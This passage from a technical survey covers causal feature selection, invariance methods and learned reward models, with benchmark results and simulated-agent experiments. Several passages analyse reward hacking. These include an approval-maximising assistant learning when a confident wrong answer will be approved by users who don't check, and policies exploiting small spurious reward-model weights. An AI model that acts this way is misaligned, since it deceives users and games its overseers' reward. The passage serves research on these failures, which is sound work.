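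Too little variation outside $S$ causes a different problem. If every training street has the same billboard, a representation that includes the billboard satisfies every requirement in training but can fail on a street with a different billboard.

The theorem takes the reward as given, so if raters reward length, length belongs in $S$.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must, in one sense, work out the causal structure by itself. If an agent makes near-optimal decisions under a large set of changes to its environment, those decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility.

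The driving payoffs illustrate the proof. Suppose the car approaches a light it can't see, and driving on is worth more than stopping only if the chance of red is below 20%. Someone tells the car that the light works normally with probability $q$, and that otherwise an engineer has forced it to green. If a normal light is red with probability $p$, the overall chance of red is $qp$. The car drives on when $q$ is small and switches to stopping once $q$ is high enough. If it switches at $q=0.4$, then $0.4p=0.2$, so $p$ must be 50%.

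The test can be repeated after telling the car that the engineer has also put the light's controller on its night programme. If the car switches at $q=0.8$, the chance of red at night is 25%. The programme therefore affects the light, and we can calculate the size of the effect from the car's choices. Further tests of this kind can trace back the causes of each variable.

If the agent is optimal under every such change, the reconstruction is exact for almost all environments. The exceptions involve coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely the utility varies but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

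The proof makes strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and some of these changes must alter the best decision. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true for a classifier but not for a self-driving car. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this last assumption.

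The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes two objections. First, in the proof the agent learns of each change directly, whereas a real agent has to detect changes through its senses. Second, the theorem is about behaviour, so being able to reconstruct a causal model from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model and consults it.

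*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals in a fixed environment. If an agent is competent at long sequences of subgoals, its policy is enough to estimate the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. When the true probability is 50%, the policy of an agent that is optimal for sequences of up to 51 subgoals gives an estimate within 10 percentage points. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not have learned these probabilities.

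### The same knowledge under different objectives

All these reconstructions start from a known objective. For example, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) lists a fully specified utility function among its algorithm's assumptions. In the test with the unseen light, the 50% result depended on the penalty for a red light being 4. If the penalty were 9, the car would drive only when the chance of red was below 10%, and the same switch at $q=0.4$ would mean that 25% of lights were red.

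Richens and colleagues describe a three-way relation between policy, goal and world model. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a goal from a policy and a model, and their theorem shows how to recover a model from a policy and a goal. An experimenter could measure the car's penalty by telling it that an engineer will force the light to red with a known probability, and otherwise to green. But this would only reveal the car's objective, which may differ from the one its designers want.

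Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for *any* utility that depends on the variables in the model. An agent that learned the model while pursuing one objective could therefore use it to pursue another. But their guarantee covers only the causes of the utility the agent was trained on, so an agent that maximises approval need not have learned anything about errors that never affect approval.

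Suppose an assistant can tell from a prompt whether the user is likely to check the answer. If the utility is correctness, this observation is nonrequisite, because the question and the answer already determine whether the answer is correct. But it is requisite if the utility is approval, because a confident wrong answer is more likely to win approval from someone who won't check. An assistant that maximises approval robustly must have learned how correctness and checking affect approval, and its best policy would use that knowledge to judge when a wrong answer will be approved.

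## Performance on data with many variables

Analysts don't know the causal graph of a real dataset in advance, so the theorems about Markov boundaries and invariance are useful only if the methods work on limited samples with many variables. Researchers test whether a method recovers causes already known from a simulation or an experiment. They also test whether a model that uses only the selected features predicts new cases better than one that uses every feature, especially when those cases come from a different setting. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

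### Recovering a known boundary

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) built SCM3K, a collection of 3,450 simulated prediction tasks. Each task has 1,000 examples and between 40 and 1,000 features. A random causal graph generates the data, so the target's true Markov boundary is known. The researchers trained six prediction methods twice, once on all the features and once on only those in the true boundary.

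With unlimited data both versions would predict equally well, because the full set contains the boundary. With 1,000 examples, the boundary usually won.

| Prediction method | Median reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but keeps every feature | 35% |
| A standard neural network | 24% |
| TabICL, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN, another network of this kind | 12% |
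| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO, which sets many coefficients to zero | 2% |

LASSO and XGBoost gain little because they already ignore most useless features while fitting. The other methods gain little below 200 features, but they gain more as the number of features grows and the boundary makes up a smaller share of them. The gains are about the same whether the simulated relationships are linear or nonlinear.

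A formula for the simplest case explains the pattern. Suppose the relationships are linear, the variables are normally distributed, and the noise in the target has variance $\sigma^2$. An ordinary regression fitted to $n$ examples, using $p$ features that include the whole boundary, has an expected squared error on new cases of

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2\,p}{n-p-1}.$$

The second term is the error added by estimating $p$ coefficients from limited data. The table below shows the results for $n=1000$, $\sigma^2=1$ and a boundary of 20 features. The last column uses the square root of the error, as SCM3K does.

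| Features in the table | Squared error, all features | Squared error, boundary only | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1% |
| 200 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 10% |
| 800 | 5.02 | 1.02 | 55% |

Once there are as many features as examples, ordinary regression breaks down and only methods that shrink or drop coefficients still work.

All these gains depend on being given the true boundary. Wan and colleagues also tried to estimate it, using Grow-Shrink, HITON and GES, which searches for a whole graph that fits the data well. GES finished 99% of tasks within the computing budget at 40 features, 77% at 60, 9% at 80 and none at 100. Grow-Shrink and HITON reached 200 features. All three ran out of budget before reaching the tables where the true boundary helps most.

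In the next table, recall is the share of the true boundary that a method found, and precision is the share of its selected features that are in that boundary. The last two columns show how often the selected features predicted better than the full set.

| Features | Method | Recall | Precision | Wins with ridge | Wins with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 0.330 | 0.826 | 7% | 1% |
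| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 0.691 | 0.844 | 49% | 21% |
| 40 | HITON | 0.432 | 0.764 | 11% | 5% |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 0.610 | 0.711 | 35% | 39% |
| 100 | HITON | 0.180 | 0.576 | 2% | 0% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 0.752 | 0.570 | 99% | 37% |
| 200 | HITON | 0.485 | 0.818 | 58% | 1% |

HITON missed about half the boundary at 200 features, with a recall of 0.485. Its recall was lower at 100 features, at 0.180, because those tables come from much denser graphs. A variable has 20 to 40 direct neighbours on average in the 100-feature graphs, compared with 2 to 8 in the 200-feature graphs.

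At 200 features the two methods had similar F1 scores, 0.633 for Grow-Shrink and 0.588 for HITON, but with ridge regression Grow-Shrink's selections beat the full feature set far more often than HITON's did. Grow-Shrink selected many more unnecessary features but missed fewer necessary ones.

### Missed features and extra features

The error formula shows why leaving out a boundary feature usually raises the error more than adding a useless one. With the same boundary of 20 features and 1,000 examples, adding one useless feature raises the expected squared error by about 0.001. Leaving out a boundary feature that has variance 1, a coefficient of 0.3, and no correlation with the others raises it by about $0.3^2 = 0.09$, almost ninety times as much. More data would shrink the first increase towards zero but leave the second unchanged.

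Very weak features are an exception. If a feature's coefficient is below about 0.03, estimating it from 1,000 examples adds more error than leaving the feature out. The best set for prediction can therefore be smaller than the true boundary.

Wan and colleagues confirmed the asymmetry by adding features to the true boundary and removing features from it. For every prediction method and table size they report, a missing feature hurt performance more than an extra one. They estimate that a selection has to include roughly 80% of the boundary before TabPFN does better with it than with the full table, and neither Grow-Shrink nor HITON reached that level. They suggest training a network to predict boundaries on simulated tables, where the true boundary is known, with a heavier penalty for missed features. The slow search would then happen once, during training, instead of once per dataset.

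Extra features can do more harm in a reward model than in ordinary prediction, because a policy can exploit them. Suppose a reward model is a regression on 200 independent features, each with variance 1, and 180 of them are unrelated to the target. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, each unrelated feature gets a coefficient of about 0.03, positive or negative, by chance. These coefficients do limited harm to prediction. But a policy that can move all 180 features by one standard deviation, each in the direction that raises the score, gains about 5 points of score without changing the target.

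Prediction and reward design also conflict over spouses, the other causes of the target's effects. On tables of 200 to 800 features, TabPFN's improvement was 11 to 21 percentage points smaller when Wan and colleagues kept only the target's direct causes and effects than when they kept the full boundary. Spouses make a large difference because they help a model interpret the effects, just as the dashboard counter's earlier reading helps it interpret the later one. Designers who exclude effects from a reward model have no use for these spouses, so they lose this part of the boundary's accuracy.

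### Data in which someone intervened

SCM3K's training and test data come from the same distribution, but the Causation and Prediction Challenge, a 2008 competition, often used test data from a different distribution. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes four tasks, each with unmanipulated training data and three test sets. One test set was also unmanipulated, and in the other two an outside agent had manipulated some of the variables. Entrants had to predict a yes-or-no target and list the features they used.

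Manipulating a variable can change the target's Markov boundary. In the earlier approval example, if someone sets the dashboard counter by hand, the counter and its earlier reading drop out of the label's boundary, leaving only the rater's belief. *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation* (Brown and Tsamardinos, 2008) describes a competition entry based on this idea. The method works out the direction of the arrows, looks for those that don't merely reflect a hidden common cause, and then selects the boundary that the target will have after the manipulation.

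The organisers scored prediction separately from recovery of the Markov blanket. According to the challenge's documentation, *LUCAS and LUCAP*, prediction on the test data decided the winner, and the recovery score was only an indicator. The documentation also warns that a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

*Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression* (Cawley, 2008) compares causal feature selection with an ordinary sparse selection method and with using every feature, on every dataset in the challenge. The causal methods selected the Markov blanket, the direct causes or the direct effects. "Somewhat surprisingly", in Cawley's words, they did not significantly improve accuracy. The algorithms may have picked the wrong features, or even the right ones may not have helped much.

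Gene experiments test more directly whether a method recovers true causes. Peters and colleagues applied ICP to gene-activity measurements from normal yeast and from strains that each lacked one gene. If ICP concludes that gene A affects gene B, an experimenter can check whether B's activity changed in a strain without A, provided the analysis left out that strain. ICP named only a few pairs of genes, but the deletion data confirmed most of them. This is consistent with ICP's guarantee against false causes, though the method leaves most of the real causes unfound.

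Kostin and colleagues found that ICP performed worse on data from human cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. They took the ten most active genes, chose one at random as the target, and ran ICP on unaltered and altered cells together. ICP rejected all 512 subsets of the other nine genes, even with fewer environments. They attribute this to the many genes left out of the analysis, which act as hidden common causes, and possibly to non-linear relationships.

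Such data are hard to interpret because nobody knows the full causal graph of a cell. The Causal Chambers, which Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann presented in 2025, are small physical machines that produce real measurements. Their causal graphs are known because their designers understand how they work. One is a tunnel with an adjustable coloured lamp, two polarising filters and several light sensors. It records 41 variables, and experimenters can set 32 of them.

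Kostin and colleagues used nine of the tunnel's variables and deliberately left out others to create hidden common causes. They trained on 30,000 measurements from three environments and predicted one sensor's reading in a fourth, where a new intervention had shifted the data strongly. A regression on all the features did worst. Anchor regression, which protects against shifts of limited size, did better, and a regression on the features ICP returned did better still. Causal selection did improve prediction in this new setting, but the experimenters were using a machine in which they could make the shift large.

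### Prediction in new settings

Causal methods have a much weaker record on data that researchers did not design for the purpose. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, or environments, and researchers train a model on some of them and test it on one left out of training. According to Nastl and Hardt's later summary, none of the specialised methods, including IRM, consistently beat ordinary training.

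Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, asked the same question about the features themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted each task's features using research and expert advice. *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them. *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the target. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. They classified high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes.

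In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, to within the margin of error. The arguably causal features came second and the causal features last. When the domain changed, accuracy fell at least as much with the causal features as with the others. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the model had only learned to predict the most common outcome.

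Five of the tasks included features that are effects of the target. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the old domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks.

Causal algorithms didn't improve on the experts' selection. IRM and similar methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP returned causes in only one of six tasks, and PC, a standard algorithm based on independence tests, in four of fourteen. PC listed the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

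Nastl and Hardt don't think their findings refute the theory, which assumes that the features include all of the target's direct causes. Their strict selections probably miss many of these causes. For hospital mortality, they kept 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. The study is therefore better evidence about the causal features that analysts can realistically identify than about a complete set of causes.

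They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If two domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, a classifier that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. A flexible model with plenty of data may come close to that optimum, and removing features can then only make the model worse.

### How large the shift must be

Nastl and Hardt's own simulations suggest that causal features win only after a strong shift. An example from Kostin and colleagues shows where the threshold lies. A target $Y$ has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

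$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = Y + \text{noise}, \qquad X_4 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

The causes and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new environment, an intervention adds $t$ to each of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, while $X_4$ still depends on $Y$ as before. The table gives the squared error of predictors fitted to unlimited data from the old environment.

| Features used | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=10$ |
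|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 11.44 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and $X_4$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ only | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 102 |

Using all four features is best until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and it beats using the causes alone until about 2.4. Many natural differences between hospitals or regions may fall below such thresholds.

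The last row shows how ICP can fail. If the training data come from two environments that differ only in $X_1$, ICP returns $X_1$ alone. This satisfies its guarantee, since $X_1$ is a true cause. But a shift in the missing cause, $X_2$, changes the target in a way $X_1$ can't predict, so the error grows even faster than with all four features. IRM doesn't help here either, because its solution is the same as ordinary regression on all four features.

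Defenders of causal methods can therefore reply that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of images with deliberate spurious correlations, makes this criticism of earlier datasets. DomainBed's datasets, apart from one with coloured digits, don't target spurious correlations. In one satellite dataset, the test images were taken years after the training images, but the correlations a model could have learned were not reversed. Two other popular datasets contain spurious correlations but have no unseen domains. The coloured digits have both, but *Spawrious* describes them as too simple to represent real images.

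However, success on an artificial benchmark may not carry over. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that the best results on the coloured digits had little correlation with performance on real medical data. It suggests that researchers had tuned their methods using the test environment, which isn't possible when the new environment is unknown. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods succeed. They name some candidates, such as predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record-keeping system.

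How methods compare also depends on whether accuracy is averaged over domains or measured in the worst one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested a method that tries to separate causes of the target from its effects. The method was about as accurate as its competitors on average, but it had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. Features that usually help can raise average accuracy even if they occasionally fail badly.

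The worst case matters most for reward models because a policy's actions can determine the shift. If the regression on all four features were the reward, a policy able to raise $X_3$ directly would keep gaining score by doing so, and nothing in the reward would make it stop at 1.2. Differences between American states or hospital wards rarely shift the data so persistently in one direction. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore good evidence about ordinary prediction but provide little about a reward under optimisation.

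### Choosing with a few new labels

Analysts don't have to choose one set of features in advance if they can get a few labels from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues fit a model to the old data for each candidate set, then use the new labels to choose among the models.

Their procedure first fits a new model to half of the new labels and discards any old model whose predictions differ too much from the new model's. If none survives, it returns the new model. This guards against *negative transfer*, in which using old data gives a worse result than using none. On the other half of the labels, it forms a weighted average of the surviving models, discards those too far from the average, and repeats until the list stops changing.

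With enough old data, the procedure can match the best candidate if every other candidate's error is higher by a margin of at least the order of

$$\frac{\log |\mathcal I|}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal I|$ is the number of candidate sets and $n$ the number of new labels. Simply picking the model with the lowest error on the new labels may require a margin of the order of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal I|/n}$, which is much larger. Take 512 candidates and a margin of 0.05. Leaving out constants, the procedure needs about 125 labels, and the simple method about 2,500.

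Kostin and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs such a margin, but only when there are two candidates. They leave open whether the logarithm is necessary when there are more.

Causal knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by shortening the list of candidates. If the analyst knows enough to cut 512 candidates to 8, the number falls from 125 to about 42. The size of the shift often matters more. For shifts that add a constant to some of the variables in a linear model, the margin between stable and unstable candidates grows with the square of the shift, so doubling the shift cuts the number of labels needed to roughly a quarter.

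The example with four features illustrates both effects. For small shifts, the procedure correctly falls back on using all the features, whatever the list of candidates. For large shifts, it finds the best stable set even if the list contains every subset and the analyst has no causal knowledge. Causal knowledge makes the most difference for medium shifts. With only four new labels, the procedure can't reliably eliminate the bad candidates there, and longer lists generally lead to larger errors. With eight labels, much of that disadvantage disappears.

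In the light tunnel, the candidates were all the subsets that passed ICP's test, rather than only the features common to all of them. The procedure had a low error with few new labels, and with more labels it did better than picking the candidate that best fit them. In the human cells, ICP accepted no subsets, so all 512 had to be candidates. Any improvement there came from the new labels, not from knowledge of causes.

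If labels from the new setting are easy to get, causal feature selection may be unnecessary. In the clinical study, models trained on a hospital's own patients nearly always did better than models built to generalise from other hospitals' data, even though the local models would learn that hospital's spurious correlations. Developers could similarly benefit from having raters judge the current policy's answers, but further training changes the policy, so the labels then describe answers it no longer gives.

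### When the variables must be learned

All the tests of recovery so far start from a table with named columns. When a method has to learn its variables from text or images, there is usually no list of true causes to check them against. Recall and precision then have no clear meaning, so researchers mostly have to judge the method by how well it predicts in new settings.

Vuong and colleagues treat an image as the product of hidden causal factors, such as a cow's shape, and hidden environmental ones, such as the grass behind it. A learned representation can fail by including the grass or by discarding part of the shape. Many methods that force representations to be similar across domains may discard part of the shape because it wasn't needed in training. This is like missing a feature in tabular data, except that a learned representation has no labelled columns to show what is missing.

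This may explain why Vuong and colleagues found that ensembles beat ordinary training on these benchmarks by a large margin, which causal theory alone would not predict. Ensembles combine several networks or average one network's weights over the course of training, and they are not designed to separate causes from other features. According to Vuong and colleagues, they help because they make a model more likely to retain information about the causal factors.

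Even with good representations, single coordinates seldom correspond to single causes. Kostin and colleagues tested this situation by predicting the lamp's brightness from photographs taken inside the light tunnel, after changes to the camera or the tunnel. They used CLIP, a pre-trained image model, to turn each photograph into 512 numbers. Since a subset of these numbers has no clear meaning, they didn't search for causal coordinates. Instead, they trained a model on each combination of three environments with each of three methods (ordinary training, IRM and one that focuses on the worst environment), which gave 21 candidates.

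The three methods produced nearly identical models when trained on all three environments, and all had high errors in the new setting. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to having too few different environments for such a flexible representation. As labels from the new setting accumulated, only their adaptive procedure moved smoothly from the best old model to one trained on the new labels. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels sometimes did worse than ignoring the old data.

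The error formula shows why a short list of candidates helps. With 1,000 labels, an ordinary regression on 512 coordinates has roughly twice the squared error that noise alone would cause, and with fewer than 512 labels the regression has no unique solution. Choosing among 21 models takes far fewer labels if one of them is clearly better than the rest.

The experimenters also set the tunnel's lamp themselves, so they know its true brightness in every photograph. They can change the camera without changing the lamp. A written answer has no separate control like this for correctness or helpfulness.

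## Experiments with simulated agents and known rewards

In a simulation, researchers write the reward function themselves, so they know which inputs it depends on. They can train a policy, measure how much true reward it earns, and check whether it relies on the right features.

### Imitators that do worse with more information

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. The earlier example of a car that brakes only when its brake indicator is already on comes from de Haan and colleagues, who reproduced the failure in five standard tasks: MountainCar (in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two policies on the same demonstrations, but one also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit in the corner of the screen.

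All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted them better but scored lower when playing the game. Across the tasks, policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. Experts often repeat their last action, so a policy that copies it predicts recorded data well but, like the car, gets stuck repeating itself once it is in control.

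De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in which nobody deliberately added a misleading input. Another team trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record predicted held-out actions better, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

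### Testing masks by acting

To repair the policies, de Haan and colleagues searched for the inputs that had caused the expert's actions. A *mask* lists the inputs a policy may use, so $n$ inputs give $2^n$ masks, which is 8 for MountainCar and 16,384 for Hopper. Training a separate policy for each mask would be slow, so they trained one network on randomly chosen masks, giving it each mask along with the inputs that mask left visible. They then compared masks in one of two ways.

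- **Asking the expert:** they collect situations in which policies with different masks disagree most, ask the expert what to do, and favour the masks whose policies agree with the answers.
- **Running the policies:** they try a mask for a whole episode, record the total reward, and use a regression to estimate how much each input adds to it.

Running the policies identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. A rival method that learns by matching the expert's behaviour needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking the expert also identified the true causes in both tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the policy gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

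In the Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Running the policies then improved performance in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it removed the loss caused by the extra digit. Asking the expert didn't work in these games, and de Haan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

The search also needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each number combined all three, the average return fell from −137 to −145 with the search by reward, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They couldn't use the PC algorithm because faithfulness fails in their setting.

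*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) presents a method for masking inputs that would mislead the imitator. The experimenter must be able to choose the state in which each run starts, but the method doesn't need a reward or an expert to question. On CartPole and on Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves its tip to a target, the method's policies performed almost as well as policies whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

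The reward-based search worked best overall, but it used the simulator's true reward, which developers who train on human judgements don't have.

### Invariance in simulated environments

Zhang and colleagues find the causes of the return by applying ICP repeatedly. They tested this method on a system with three variables, in which the first affects the second, the second affects the third, and the third affects nothing. Using data from three training environments, the method correctly selected the first two. They then set the third variable to new values. This didn't affect a regression on the selected variables, but a regression on all three had a small weight on the third by chance, so its error grew without limit as the values became more extreme.

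ICP can't handle images, so for those they trained a neural network that splits its description of each image into two parts. The shared part has to predict the reward and what happens next in every environment, and the other part holds whatever is specific to one environment. A second network is trained to predict the environment from the shared part, and training penalises the first network when those predictions are accurate. This method is based on invariance, but it doesn't return a list of selected features, and ICP's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

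They tried it in three settings with two training environments each.

- In videos of a running robot with a different background colour in each environment, the method predicted the robot's movements against new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled data. IRM improved very slowly and was hard to tune.
- When policies learned to imitate an expert from images taken at two camera angles, the method did better than ordinary training at a new angle, but a carefully tuned IRM did better still. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IRM benefited from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the policy improves.
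- In a cart-and-pole task, they added noise to the true readings and supplied noise-free copies, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The copies were tempting because they were cleaner, but in the test environment the multiplier was 3. The method lost much less performance there than either ordinary training or IRM.

In each case the researchers knew which feature was spurious and made it vary between the training environments. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work if the available environments shared a spurious feature.

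### Masking what the agent can't affect

An agent that can choose its own actions can run experiments without an expert, a reward or several environments. Liu and colleagues use such experiments in Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), which keeps only the inputs that respond to the agent's actions.

1. The agent makes 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple built-in pattern of movement, and 80 more in which every action is random.
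2. For each input and each run, the method calculates how much the input typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps. The longer gaps are there to catch delayed effects.
3. A t-test compares the two sets of runs for each input and gap.
4. After a correction for the number of tests, the mask keeps any input with a significant difference at one or more gaps.

The correction matters because there are so many tests. With 100 irrelevant inputs and three gaps, there are 300 tests where there is no real effect, and at the usual 5% threshold about 15 of them would give a false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and counts the first $k$ results as positive.

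Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in a particular way. In one set of experiments, 8.7% of the selected inputs were false discoveries, against a target of 5%. A stricter correction that allows for any kind of dependence removed all the false discoveries, while the share of true inputs found fell only from 97.5% to 95.4%.

Liu and colleagues tested IBD on six simulated control tasks, adding 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant inputs, or distractors, to make 12 settings. Some distractors had the scale and rhythm of real sensor readings, and others drifted with the agent's progress. They then trained a policy on the inputs each method selected. The table gives the average return in seven of the settings. The mutual-information method ranks inputs by how much they reveal about the actions in ordinary data, and the researchers gave it the number of true inputs to select.

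| Task | Distractors | All inputs | Mutual information | IBD | True inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run | 6 | 508 | 161 | 429 | 472 |
| cheetah_run | 50 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| cheetah_run | 100 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| walker_walk | 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| reacher_hard | 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| finger_spin | 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| hopper_hop | 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

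By the paper's count, IBD matched the policy with only the true inputs in 11 of the 12 settings. The largest shortfall was on finger_spin. The 11 include hopper_hop, where every policy failed, so the choice of inputs did not cause the failure. Selection gave no advantage when the ratio of distractors to true inputs was low. The walker has 24 true inputs, and a policy that saw all of them plus 50 distractors did better than one with IBD's mask. The performance of policies that saw every input collapsed once distractors outnumbered true inputs by roughly three to one.

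Another experiment tested confounding by having a hidden process both disturb the agent's actions and drive 12 distractors, so the distractors correlated with the actions but did not respond to them. The mutual-information method selected 8.5 of the 12 distractors on average, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.40. IBD, which chooses its actions at random, kept an F1 score between 0.93 and 0.95.

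The results on reacher_hard also suggest that missing a true input lowers return more than including a distractor. One rival method selected six inputs for this task, two of them distractors, and its return was 28, compared with 929 for IBD. Liu and colleagues blame the distractors, but the task has exactly six true inputs, so the method must also have missed two of them. With 100 distractors, IBD selected all six true inputs and about one distractor on average, and its return was still 907. The missing inputs therefore seem the more likely cause of the rival method's low return, as they were in the tests on simulated tables.

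None of these experiments include an input that matters but that the agent can't control, like the traffic light in the earlier driving example. Liu and colleagues call everything outside the agent's control a distractor. They note that finding what an optimal policy needs is a different objective from finding what the agent can affect. But the open problems they list, such as indirect effects of actions and distractors that depend on the policy, don't include relevant inputs that the agent can't affect.

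One of the paper's examples, a robot arm reaching for a target, illustrates the problem. The paper lists the target's position among the readings that the arm's commands influence, but reaching for a target doesn't move it. The reacher_hard task avoids the difficulty because it gives the policy the target's position relative to the fingertip, which changes whenever the arm moves. If the task gave the target's coordinates instead, they would stay fixed during each run, so IBD would hide them and the policy wouldn't have the target's location.

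IBD doesn't use the reward, so it can't detect such a loss. De Haan and colleagues' search by reward would detect it, because a policy without access to the target would get less reward.

### Learned rewards that pass their tests

The policies so far learned from a true reward or an expert. Tien and colleagues studied what happens when the reward must be learned from comparisons. They took an expert policy for each task, replaced a varying share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. They then compared every pair of runs, 52,326 in total, and labelled each comparison using the true reward. The labels therefore had no bias or error, and the reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depended on.

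| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward. The failures therefore came from the reward model, not from poor policy optimisation.

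More comparisons didn't reliably improve the policy. On Reacher, increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13 to −43. The policy trained on the true reward had a return of −6.

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target and on the force the arm uses. In the training runs, faster rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave rotation speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the ranking of the recorded runs, because the arm seldom moved very fast in them. The trained policy folded the arm and spun it far faster than in most of those runs, so the small weight produced a large score.

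Tien and colleagues then deleted the inputs that the true reward doesn't use, such as joint angles and rotation speeds. Performance on Reacher improved dramatically. When they deleted only some of these inputs, performance fell almost in proportion to how many remained. But they knew which inputs to delete because they had the formula for the reward, and developers who had that formula wouldn't need to learn a reward from comparisons.

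Tien and colleagues didn't search for the Markov boundary, and such a search might not have found the right inputs. The arm's joint angles determine where its fingertip is, so the angles and the target's coordinates together give the exact distance to the target. The inputs therefore contain two sufficient sets, one with the fingertip's offset from the target and another with the angles and coordinates. As with the duplicate features discussed earlier, we can't tell from the data which set to use.

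Deleting distractors didn't help on the Feeding task, where the learned reward led the agent to move the spoon behind the patient's head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth determines the true reward, so a perfect feature selector would keep it. The model had the right variable but learned the wrong function of it, because the spoon almost never went behind the head in the training runs. Feature selection can't fix this error, but adding comparisons that include such positions might.

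Itch scratching was even harder. The robot has to touch the right spot, move a certain distance from its last point of contact, and not press too hard. The researchers tried adding data, enlarging the network and deleting the distractors, but none of these produced a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had happened. The network had already had access to all the causes, but it hadn't learned how to combine them.

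### Noise and hidden features

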